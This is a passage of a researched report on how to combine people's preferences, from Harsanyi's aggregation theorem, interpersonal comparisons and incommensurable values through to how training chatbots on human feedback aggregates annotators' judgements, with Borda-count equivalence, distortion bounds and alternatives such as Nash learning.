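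The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second assumption in 1967. Suppose two patients need the last dose of a medicine and would benefit equally. If their weights are equal, the theorem implies that tossing a coin for the dose is no better than handing it to the first patient. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives the second patient a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that if people mind being denied a chance, their utilities should already include that. But this doesn't answer the objection if the coin toss would be fairer even when neither patient minded.

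### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi's theorem adds up numbers that economists derive from people's preferences between gambles. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these numbers might not measure well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being, and two people have 10 units of well-being between them. Their utilities add up to about 4.5 if each has 5 units, but only about 3.2 if one has all 10. With this utility function, Harsanyi's theorem supports giving priority to people who are badly off.

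The square root also describes someone who avoids risk. Such a person would rather have 5 units of well-being for certain than an even chance of 10 or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links how much risk people should take with their own well-being to how much inequality a group should accept. To get from the theorem to utilitarianism, one must also hold that a person with a good life should be indifferent to a gamble that would either double their well-being or destroy it, which few people find plausible at first.

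Harsanyi's second argument for utilitarianism makes the same link. In it, you choose between the health proposals without knowing which group you belong to, and you are equally likely to belong to any of them. The second proposal would save you $68 on average, but you would have a one-in-three chance of saving only a dollar. The third would save you $51 for certain. Harsanyi thought a rational person would choose the option with the highest expected utility, while Rawls thought a person who knew so little about their own position should choose the option with the best worst case.

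Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" had an exact numerical meaning before economists began to measure it with gambles. In an analogy from Greaves that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat, warehouse workers can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door. But "twice the size" could mean twice the height, twice the area of a side or twice the volume. Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", because if well-being is similarly vague, Harsanyi was free to choose a way of measuring it.

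Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the theorem differently. They start from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk. If that ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's assumptions, his theorem yields a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen ignored a feature of expected utility theory, but doesn't accept that the reply based on this feature settles the matter.

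Greaves's defence works only if no other measure has a better claim to be called "well-being". Even then, as Greaves accepts, it doesn't settle how much weight each person's well-being should get. A judge who counted Ann's points five times as heavily as Ben's would meet all three of Harsanyi's assumptions. To rule that out, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which an outcome gets neither better nor worse if two people swap levels of well-being and nothing else changes. But to apply that principle, a judge must compare Ann's well-being with Ben's.

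### When people also disagree about facts

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) show what can go wrong when people disagree about them. Two gentlemen are about to fight a duel to the death, although either can back out. Each scores winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is 85% sure that he will win. Each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting, so both prefer to fight. By the usual Pareto principle, the duel is better for the pair.

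But they can't both be right, since the chances they give themselves of winning add up to 170%. An observer who averages their beliefs would give each man an even chance and an expected value of −2 from fighting, and so would call off a duel that both men want.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, prove that this conflict is general. They consider procedures that combine people's beliefs into one group belief and, separately, their values into group values. They require that the group's belief match its members' beliefs when those all agree, and that the group never choose an option when everyone prefers another. The only procedures that meet both conditions adopt one person's beliefs and ignore everyone else's.

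In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) concludes that unanimous preferences should carry no weight when people hold them for conflicting reasons. In his example, an international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people expect the bridge to end their old way of life, and welcome this. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge not to affect it. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it.

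Supporters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also agreed for different reasons. But a Baptist and an atheist can both get what they want from religious freedom, whereas the bridge is bound to disappoint one of the two groups. Mongin's argument is most convincing when people's beliefs contradict each other, as in the bridge example. Agreement deserves much more weight when people value different effects of the same law but agree on what those effects will be.

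Gilboa and colleagues suggest a weaker rule, under which society has to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the chances involved. They prove that society's values are then a weighted sum of people's values, and its beliefs a weighted sum of people's beliefs. The duel no longer causes a problem, because the two men disagree about its likely result.

Averaging beliefs can still go wrong if people have private evidence. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. An observer asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who drew a white ball will say "odd", because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is two, which is even. Averaging their answers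 would give the wrong result, but the two people could easily get the right one by telling each other what they had seen.

Compromise can also be difficult when people can't give exact probabilities and instead work with a set of possible ones. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that even if they all share the same set, one version of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting everyone's tastes.

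### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. Answering that means comparing the friends' gains, as the sum rule requires. The minimum rule requires comparing how well off they are to begin with, to find who is worst off. Without some comparison of this kind, nobody can say that one person's gain is large enough to justify another's loss.

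The product rule doesn't need a common scale. Suppose we multiply all of Ann's numbers by ten. Under the sum rule, giving her the whole estate now scores 100, which beats the swap's 80 + 7 = 87, although nobody's preferences have changed. Under the product rule, the swap's score rises from 56 to 560 and an equal share's from 25 to 250, so the swap still wins.

But the product rule depends on what each person would get without a deal. Suppose that without any of the three health proposals, the department would close and every visit would cost another $100. Measured from there, the second proposal saves the groups $101, $201 and $201, and the third saves them $151 each. The second now has the higher product, about 4.1 million to 3.4 million. Prices under the proposals are the same as before, but the product rule gives a different result because having no deal would be worse. The sum and minimum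 rules would give the same results as before.

The product rule also ignores whether one person has more at stake than the other, which many people would think important. If Ben needs the orchard to earn a living and Ann merely likes the view, a common scale could show that he has more at stake, but that would not change the compromise the rule picks.

A group can decide without comparing anyone's utilities, for example by using the Borda count. Many people once claimed that collective choice requires such comparisons. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that the Borda count refutes a narrow version of this claim, but defends a broader version. A Borda count can't show that the losers lost less than the winners gained.

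Researchers have proposed many ways to put people on a common scale. The table lists several, with the main drawback of each.

| Way of setting the scale | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Score everyone's best option 1 and their worst option 0 | A person choosing between two similar lunches counts as much as a person whose life is at stake |
| Give everyone's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around the average | This still assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake |
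| Count the smallest changes in happiness that each person can notice | This assumes that only happiness matters, and that a barely noticeable change is worth the same to everyone |
| Ask how many people would have to get a small benefit to match one person getting a large one | This assumes that well-being should be added up, which is what the sum rule has to justify |
| Ask how many years in one state are as good as one year in a better state | This assumes that each extra year adds as much as the last |
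| Measure hormones or the activity of nerve cells | The same physical change may affect well-being differently in different circumstances |

Maya's and Tom's scores used the first method, since each parent's favourite school scored 10 and the council's leftover place scored 0. Sen argued that this method is no fairer than others that look just as symmetrical, such as making each person's scores add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively prefers equal variance, because it best captures the idea of giving everyone an equal say. Giving everyone an equal say is a reasonable aim for a voting system, but it is different from accurately measuring how much each person would gain.

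Such scales also have to stay fixed from one decision to the next. Suppose each school governor resets their scale for each pair of options, giving 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other. Adding up the scores is then the same as taking a majority vote, which brings back the governors' cycle over the library, the garden and the minibus. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that every method of this type can produce cycles if people reset the scale for each decision.

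In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends comparisons based on the smallest noticeable change in happiness. Harsanyi prefers educated guessing. If all differences between people's tastes come from their genes, upbringing and experience, then some general law of psychology connects those causes to how much each person enjoys things. Nobody knows this law in any detail, so people have to estimate. Harsanyi admits that they will make mistakes, especially about people from very different cultures, and that he might never find out whether admirers of an obscure form of abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim.

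He has a good point that uncertain comparisons can still be meaningful. Nearly everyone would agree that a man with a broken leg needs a lift to hospital more than his neighbour needs one to the cinema. But his estimates are least reliable where values differ most, which is where people most need a common scale.

### Which compromise people prefer

Moore and colleagues asked American adults online to choose the "best compromise" in cases like the health department's. The proposals cut costs, waiting times or travel times, or added years to people's lives. In the main set of cases, each group's gain was 1, 51 or 101, and the three groups were the same size. About a hundred people saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts.

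When the sum and product rules disagreed, 116 of the 216 answers given without charts followed the product rule, 37 followed the sum rule, and 63 chose the proposal that neither rule recommended. Random guessing would have produced about 72 of each. With charts, between 145 and 165 answers followed the product rule, even though some charts showed totals as areas, which might have been expected to favour the sum rule.

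The people without charts may not have understood the questions well. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers chose it, compared with 44 expected from guessing. With charts, at least 85 did.

In the health department's case, the minimum rule and the product rule pick the same proposal, so it can't distinguish between them. Moore and colleagues compared the two rules separately and found that people strongly preferred the product rule. They also tested versions of the sum rule that subtract a penalty for inequality. However large the penalty, people preferred the product rule's choice whenever the two rules chose differently. In earlier experiments they cite, people preferred the highest total to the best result for the worst-off.

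The results may not apply to other countries, to groups of different sizes, or to decisions where nobody knows exactly what each group will get. The two rules also usually agree. They disagreed in fewer than 1% of the possible cases built from gains of 1, 51 and 101, and in 17% of cases with random gains between 1 and 101. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing collections of moral judgements, the rules disagreed in about 1.5% of cases in one collection and about 1% or less in two others.

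The wording may also have mattered. Someone could think the third proposal is the best *compromise*, because it treats the groups alike, and still think the second is the best policy.

It is also hard to tell whether these people were rejecting the sum rule. Multiplying gains gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms, so a utilitarian who believes that each group's well-being rises with the logarithm of its saving would also pick the third proposal, which scores about 11.8 to the second's 9.2. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* similarly suggests that intuitions about how to share out good things may be a poor guide to how to share out utility, which should already reflect how much those things are worth to each person. But a second $50 off a doctor's bill is worth nearly as much as the first to most people, so this kind of utilitarian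 reasoning probably doesn't explain all the answers.

A compromise needs people to accept it, and surveys of this kind can show which compromises people are likely to accept, but they can't show that a rule is correct. Some people find Harsanyi's assumptions obvious and also find it obvious that the third proposal is best even when the numbers already measure utility. They have to give up one of those beliefs, and knowing how many others share the second won't tell them which one.

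### Values with no common measure

So far, this report has assumed that each person can weigh everything they care about on a single scale. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy can conflict, and that there is no common measure for ranking them. For example, a woman can't live both as a nun and as a mother, and on this view there may be no fact about how much of the value of one life would make up for losing the value of the other.

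In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) uses Berlin's view to argue that no consistent utility function could represent human values completely. An engineer might instead score each value separately and discard only the options that score worse than another option on some values and better on none, but several options usually remain. Choosing among them requires weighting the values, picking arbitrarily or asking a person to decide. For example, a website's moderators must sometimes choose between free expression and users' safety, and Spizzirri holds that there are no correct weights for these values.

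If Berlin is right, Harsanyi's theorem fails at the start, because expected utility theory assumes that a person can rank any two options.

One reply is that people make such choices all the time. A government that spends £2 million on a safer road junction but refuses to spend £200 million has limited what it will pay to save lives. This shows that people can act as if values had a common measure, but not that the government's choice was the only correct one. The political theorist Alan Brown replies instead that people can compare liberty and equality by how much each contributes to human good. Berlin's followers would answer that human good is itself made up of the values in conflict.

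Philosophers use small improvements to test whether these choices are hard because the options are equally good. Suppose a student can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician. If the two careers were exactly equal, another £100 a year for the lawyer should settle the matter, but for most people it wouldn't. This is some evidence that the careers are not equal, though the student may just be unsure which is better.

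Even if no exact weights are correct, some are clearly wrong. A judge would be mistaken to give mercy no weight, or to never punish anybody. If every reasonable set of weights favours the same option, people can choose it without deciding which set is right. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* suggests, more speculatively, that a government could put incommensurable values on scales with the same spread. If a development programme would raise people's well-being but damage the environment, the two values would then get equal consideration. Berlin could fairly ask why one shouldn't count twice as much as the other.

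### Who counts

Harsanyi's theorem specifies how to combine the utilities of a fixed list of people, but it can't determine who should be on the list. If Lena had her own column in her parents' table, a different school might win.

*Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* uses the theorem to reach conclusions that many people find off-putting. If animals count, there may be a strong case for putting their welfare ahead of humans', given how the world is today. If people who might exist in the future count, the most important moral task might be to make sure that as many of them as possible exist. Someone who rejects these conclusions can keep the theorem and count fewer beings, but then has to explain why the others don't count.

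When a decision affects how many people will exist, the sum rule could also mean maximizing either total or average well-being. These always go together when the population is fixed, but they can conflict when it changes. If a policy turned a population of one billion people with 10 units of well-being each into one of four billion with 5 each, total well-being would double and average well-being would halve. The other rules also have problems. Adding one person with a very hard life could lower the minimum, however well everyone else was doing. The product rule compares each person's result with what they would get without a deal, and it is unclear what that means for someone who would never have been born.

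No rule for combining utilities can settle these disputes, because nobody can calculate the sum, product or minimum until they decide whose utilities to include. The antinatalists whom Vinding describes and the utilitarians who want an enormous future population could both use the sum rule and still disagree completely.

### What "best" can mean

In the weakest sense, a compromise is best if no other option is a Pareto improvement on it. The second and third health proposals both pass this test. In a large country, a great many policies pass it, including some that treat people very badly, because almost any change leaves somebody worse off.

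In a stronger sense, a compromise is best according to a stated rule, for a stated list of people. The minimum and sum rules also need a way to compare people, and the product rule needs a disagreement point. Once these are specified, "best" has a definite meaning, and two people who disagree about the health proposals can find out whether they are using different rules, scales or facts. No argument for a particular rule is strong enough to make everyone adopt it. Harsanyi's is the most impressive, but it depends on assumptions that a reasonable person can reject, and it doesn't determine how much weight each person gets.

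Some decisions don't depend on the exact rule or scale. On the parents' original scores, Park Road with a lift has the highest sum, product and minimum. Its sum stays the highest as long as one of Tom's points is worth between 0.6 and 1.33 of Maya's. If they agree that neither has much more at stake than the other, they can choose Park Road without settling the exchange rate.

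## Can an AI learn a population's best compromise from its judgements?

AI companies already combine many people's judgements into a single standard. They show people pairs of answers from a chatbot, ask which is better, and train the chatbot to give more answers like the ones people chose. Engineers call this learning from human feedback, and according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading AI laboratories use it. The method treats everyone's choices as if they came from one typical person. Training produces one set of scores for the answers even when people disagree, so it has to settle the disagreement somehow.

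### From comparisons to scores

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Annotators, who are often paid contractors, read a question and two possible answers, and pick the better one.
2. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score.
3. They adjust the chatbot so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before.

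In the second step, each comparison adds a penalty, called the logistic loss, to a running total:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

Here r is the score. The loss is about 0.13 if the winner scores 2 points more than the loser, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if the loser scores 2 points more. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss.

The formula comes from the model of noisy choice that Maya could have used to work out how much Ruth preferred salad to cake. Suppose 70 out of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The loss is smallest when A scores ln(70/30), or about 0.85, more than B, because at that gap the model predicts a 70% chance of choosing A. Treating the other 30 choices as noise makes good sense if the annotators were checking a sum and 30 slipped up, but less sense if they were judging how bluntly a doctor should talk to a dying patient, since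 the 30 may have meant what they said. Training produces the same gap in both cases because it uses only the annotators' choices, not their reasons.

### Why the scores amount to a Borda count

Suppose the five parents choosing a school trip become annotators, and the chatbot can recommend the zoo, the museum or the beach. As before, three put the zoo first and the beach last, and two put the museum first and the zoo last. If every pair comes up equally often, the scores with the smallest loss are about 0.31 for the museum, 0 for the zoo and −1.24 for the beach.

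| Comparison | Parents who choose the first | What the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Zoo or museum | 60% | 42% |
| Zoo or beach | 60% | 78% |
| Museum or beach | 100% | 82% |

None of the predictions is right, and no three scores could make them all right, but each place's predicted average matches its actual average. The museum wins 70% of its comparisons on average, the zoo 60% and the beach 20%. These averages are the Borda count written as percentages, so the museum comes first, as it did when the parents voted by Borda count.

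Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that this always happens if the reward model can give each answer any score and has unlimited data. Raising one answer's score slightly, while leaving the others alone, lowers the total loss if the scores predict too few wins for that answer and increases it if they predict too many. At the smallest possible loss, neither raising nor lowering the score helps, so the answer's predicted average win rate must equal its real one. For an answer with score t, the predicted rate is the average of 1/(1 + e^(−(t − r(z)))) over its possible rivals z. This average always increases with t, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score, and vice versa. Ernst Zermelo published the underlying equation in 1929, in a paper on ranking the players in a tournament.

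The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. That is a reasonable way to find a compromise, although critics think it rewards blandness. But engineers can change the voting rule without noticing. Before training, many teams replace the split among annotators with the majority's choice, assuming that the minority's choices are noise. Training then ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, and the zoo comes first because it beats both alternatives.

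The third step can make the chatbot recommend one option almost every time, even if that option scores only slightly higher. If the chatbot used to recommend the zoo and the museum equally often, gentle training on these scores makes it about 1.4 times as likely to recommend the museum as the zoo. Training ten times as strong makes it about 21 times as likely, so parents who prefer the zoo will rarely see it suggested.

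### Copies

Dropping the beach changed which trip won the parents' Borda count, and adding copies of a trip can change it too. Suppose the chatbot produces three more descriptions of the museum trip, with slightly different wording. The parents don't care about the wording, so each version wins half its comparisons with the other versions. Each version now wins 58% of its comparisons on average. The zoo still wins 60%, so it takes first place even though no parent has changed their mind.

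A chatbot tends to produce many paraphrases of a few basic answers, so training data could easily contain clusters of near-identical answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in 2025 that the standard method is vulnerable to these clusters, and proposed a repair that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, so that adding another near-copy makes almost no difference. But somebody has to choose how to measure the similarity between answers. An engineer may treat "See a doctor" and "see a doctor if it gets worse" as paraphrases, even though a patient may consider them very different advice.

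### Answers that everyone prefers can lose

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher score. The Borda count always meets this condition, but Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model can violate it. Real reward models also have to score answers that no annotator has seen, so their scores can't be set independently for each answer. The scores are instead based on weighted features that many answers share, so changing the weights to improve one score alters others.

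*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this goes wrong with just one judge. Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.1 points for each unit of detail and 1 point for each unit of accuracy.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The judge prefers C to B. Suppose engineers limit how large the reward model's weights can be, so that more weight on accuracy means less on detail. The comparisons of A with B and with C depend almost entirely on detail, and the differences are large. The differences between B and C are only a hundredth of a unit. Training therefore reduces the loss most by putting nearly all the weight on detail, so C scores lower than B.

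When there are several judges, their disagreement has much the same effect as a limit on the weights, so nobody has to impose one. If some judges prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, a large gap between the two scores badly mispredicts some of their judgements, so training keeps the weights small. A small difference that all the judges agree on can then be outweighed by large differences that they disagree on.

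A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the same failure can occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a simple neural network of any fixed width with limits on its parameters. They suspect, but haven't proved, that it can also occur in the much larger networks behind chatbots.

Changing the data instead can guarantee that training respects unanimous preferences, including on pairs of answers that nobody has compared. The guarantee holds for scores that are weighted sums of features if the comparisons evenly cover every possible mix of feature differences, all the differences are the same size, and at least two judges differ. Engineers can rescale the differences fairly easily, but covering the mixes evenly may require collecting more comparisons.

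This failure arises only when voters are unanimous, which is rare among thousands of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy worry more about companies that train a chatbot on a short list of written principles. In their analysis, each principle is a voter, and an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could get the higher score. Their results show that this can happen, but not how often it happens in the chatbots people use.

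Even with ideal data, the scores may go against the majority on some pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. If 51% of voters want one thing and 49% another, a strict majority requirement gives the 51% everything, then gives the other side everything when a few people change their minds.

### What comparisons hide

So far the scores have had to reflect only which answer each person prefers. For the sum rule, they must also reflect how strongly each person prefers it. Suppose 60 people each gain 1 point from answer A and 40 people each gain 10 points from answer B. A wins a vote 60 to 40, but it produces only 60 points in total, while B would produce 400.

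As with Ruth's lunches, noisy choices can reveal some information about how much people have at stake. In the standard formula, the 60 people with 1 point at stake might each choose A 73% of the time, while those with 10 points at stake would almost always choose B. A would get 44% of the choices and B would win, as the sum rule recommends. If everyone's choices became three times as sensitive to what is at stake, the 60 people would choose A 95% of the time, and A would win with 57%. More careful annotators would therefore produce a worse result by the sum rule.

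This way of detecting strong feelings relies on people being inconsistent only when they don't much care. The participants who chose between kidney patients were least consistent on the pairs with the most trade-offs, which suggests that people also waver when a choice is hard. A parent torn between two treatments for a child may therefore answer as inconsistently as someone who doesn't much care about the choice.

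An even split is even harder to interpret. If 100 people each choose once between two answers, the data will look about the same whether they are all indifferent and choose at random or half are fiercely attached to one answer and half to the other. A compromise that everybody finds tolerable would be pointless in the first population but might prevent a serious conflict in the second.

### How much welfare can be lost

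Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by its "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any chatbot could have given people to the average utility the trained chatbot gives them. The best possible distortion is 1. Choosing A over B in the last example gives a ratio of 400 to 60, or about 6.7.

They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices follow the noisy formula with the same β, which measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. Some loss is then unavoidable, even with unlimited data. Suppose β is 5 and one answer, X, is worth 1 to 20% of people and 0 to the rest. Every other answer is worth 0 to X's supporters and 0.1 to everyone else. X's average utility is 0.2, and every other answer's is 0.08. But when people compare X with any other answer, the strong preferences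 of the 20% almost exactly offset the weak preferences of the 80%, so each answer wins about half the time. The other answers also split evenly against one another. If each person makes only one choice, no method can pick X out of a long list except by luck, so any method will usually choose an answer with an average utility of 0.08 instead of 0.2.

In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

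(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers and each person makes one comparison. For large β this is about β/2. Without the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, standard training has a distortion of at least about β when β is large, and never more than the square of the formula above.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for standard training, without the penalty |
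|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. Engineers set up a game between two versions of a chatbot, instead of giving answers scores, and each version does well if people prefer its answers to the other's. They look for a version that no rival can beat more than half the time, often by training the chatbot against earlier versions of itself. If one answer beats every other in a head-to-head vote, this version always gives that answer, so it would recommend the zoo to the parents. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, as they did for the school governors, it mixes its answers, so it would recommend the library, the garden and the minibus a third of the time each.

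The guarantee holds because the possible rivals include the chatbot with the highest average utility, even though nobody can identify it. Like any other rival, it can't win more than half its comparisons. If it were enormously better on average, people would have chosen it more than half the time.

That guarantee is about the worst case, and Nash learning can still choose badly. If everyone reliably chooses the answer they prefer, it picks an answer that gives 60 people 1 point each over one that gives 40 people 10 points each. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the result, but adding near-copies can.

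The penalty for moving away from the original chatbot makes the standard method's worst case much worse. Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers.

| Answer | Value to 1,999 people in 2,000 | Value to the other person | In the comparisons | From the original chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | Rare | Common |
| B | 0 | 1 | Rare | Common |
| C | 1 | 0 | Very common | Almost never |

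Nearly every comparison that includes A or B is against C, which almost always wins. B beats C slightly more often than A does, because one person likes B very much, so B gets a higher score than A. The penalty stops the chatbot from switching to C, so training makes it give B. The average person gets 0.0005 when they could have had 0.1, about 200 times as much. Gölz and colleagues prove that such losses can grow exponentially with β, and can be arbitrarily large if the pairs are chosen in certain lopsided ways. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in these cases.

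Such an extreme mismatch between the comparisons and the chatbot's own answers may be unusual. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend the standard method as "a decent utilitarian aligner". They focus on this mismatch and analyse a version of the method that clips extreme scores. Gölz and colleagues had left open how bad the losses could be when the comparisons come from the chatbot's usual answers. The exponential result is a good reason to collect comparisons of answers from the chatbot that engineers are about to train, but it is not strong evidence that existing chatbots are hundreds of times worse than they could be.

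### Asking a little more

Many of these limits come from collecting one anonymous choice per person, and a second choice helps. In the example of the even split, researchers could ask everybody again, with the wording changed so that people don't just repeat themselves. The fierce partisans would all stick to their side, but about half of the indifferent people would switch. The totals would be 50–50 both times, so the researchers must know which two choices came from the same person to see the difference.

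Halpern and colleagues report two recent studies that prove much stronger results. One shows that if people's values are weighted sums of known features, and some further conditions hold, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what share of the population holds each set of values, while one is too few. The other shows that, under suitable conditions, asking people to pick the best of three answers reveals essentially everything about the mix of preferences. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

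Knowing the mix matters most to someone who doesn't accept the sum rule. Suppose one answer is worth 2 points to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Their totals are equal, but the product rule and the minimum rule favour the first. A designer could not work out which answer those two rules favour from any number of single comparisons. If the designer knew the full mix, they could apply any of the three rules.

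The extra questions add little work, but the conditions are hard to meet. The features have to capture what people care about, and asking each person for two comparisons is useful only with a great many people. The questions also don't create a common scale, so the designer still has to choose one.

### Finding the best compromise in real data

If a designer knows each person's values and accepts some scale for adding them together, finding the compromise with the highest total can be easy. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each person's values are a set of weights on known features. They summarise all of an AI's decisions by its "impact", meaning how much of each feature its choices deliver compared with choosing by coin toss.

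Suppose an AI allocates kidneys. Compared with recipients chosen by coin toss, the people it chooses gain 4 more years of life on average but have waited 1 year less. Someone who gives 3 points to each year of life and 1 to each year of waiting would score the AI's choices 3 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 11 points above the coin's. Someone who gives 1 point to each year of life and 6 to each year of waiting would score them 1 × 4 − 6 × 1 = −2, and so would prefer the coin.

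Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the impact, and so is the total. The impacts that an AI could achieve form a solid shape with flat sides, and the highest total is always at one of its corners. Computers routinely solve these problems, which are called linear programs. For the sum rule, the solution is to average everyone's weights and always choose the option that the average favours.

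A designer can also set a floor, such as a rule that nobody may do worse than they would with a coin flip. The floor rules out some options but leaves the problem linear. The solution is the same as under the sum rule with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on four collections of real choices: between kidney patients, recipients of donated food, victims of a self-driving car in the Moral Machine experiment, and chatbot answers judged by annotators in five countries. The table shows how often their estimates of a person's weights predicted choices that weren't used to make the estimates. The last column shows how much of the best possible total would be lost by picking a person at random for each decision and doing what that person would want. As with the parents' ballots in a hat, nobody can gain by lying under that rule.

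| Choices | People in the prediction test | Choices per person | Correct predictions | Loss from following a random person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 77 | 480 | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Donated food | 19 | 45 | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 200 | 69 | 60.1% | 41.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 2,387 | 57 | 74.5% | 26.0% |

The last column matters because ordinary feedback training can amount to the same thing. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, on average, this training has the same effect as answering each question as a randomly chosen annotator would. The proof assumes that the AI gets the same mix of questions in use as in training, and that it chooses answers with the probabilities given by its scores. The effect is different if engineers push the AI to always give the top-scoring answer.

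For kidneys and food, people, like Maya and Ruth, mostly agreed about which features were good but disagreed about how much they mattered. For the self-driving car and the chatbot, they often disagreed about whether a feature was good at all. In the chatbot data, the sum rule, ordinary feedback training and the random-person rule each left some annotators worse off than a coin flip would have. A floor protected them but lowered the average. Most of that drop was due to a few people whose values were far from everyone else's.

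The calculation is exact, but the values that go into it are estimates. In the Moral Machine data, the estimated weights predicted new choices correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the calculated compromise is best for modelled people who may not closely resemble the real ones. The kidney estimates are much better, and they are close to the limit of accuracy because participants who saw the same pair again changed their answer 6.9% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues also checked whether more complicated values would change the results. In the kidney data, these values predicted choices slightly better, but leaving them out reduced total welfare by only about 1%.

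### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

A person's choices may not show what they value, no matter how many choices an AI sees. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions, fads and social pressure. If someone puts their career before their family, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from fear of what colleagues would think. If someone scrolls through social media until two in the morning, a system that learns from choices will conclude that they wanted to, even if they were acting on impulse.

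Preferences also leave out reasons. One group might want to protect free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another might want to limit harmful speech because it threatens people's dignity. If they discussed these reasons, they could perhaps find a rule that serves both aims. An AI that learns only from their rankings gets opposing preferences without the reasons, and can do little except weigh one group's preferences against the other's.

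Economists have tried to correct preferences by discarding choices people made because of addiction or poor information. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody then has to decide what counts as addiction or good information, and that preferences can't settle this. They want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about, why, and how their values support one another. They admit this approach is still mostly theoretical.

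The objection is sound, but the alternative has the same difficulty. A model that separates real values from cravings needs a standard for telling them apart, and people disagree about that too, as a monk and a gambler would. Choices at least come from the people themselves, while a designer who corrects those choices may be substituting the designer's own values.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to let the people set the standard. They define values as the criteria that someone uses to make a choice and cares about for more than practical reasons. If you are choosing a restaurant for catching up with an old friend, wanting a place where the two of you can talk intimately is one of your values, but needing it to be open is only practical.

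In their method, a chatbot interviews people about a specific situation, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, and writes down what each person thinks the adviser should pay attention to. One person might want the adviser to help her make her own choice without pressing any other agenda, while another might want the adviser to help her find someone with more life experience. People then see pairs of these values and say which is wiser in that situation. The results form a "moral graph", a network of arrows from each value to those that people consider wiser. The inventors tried the method on 500 Americans.

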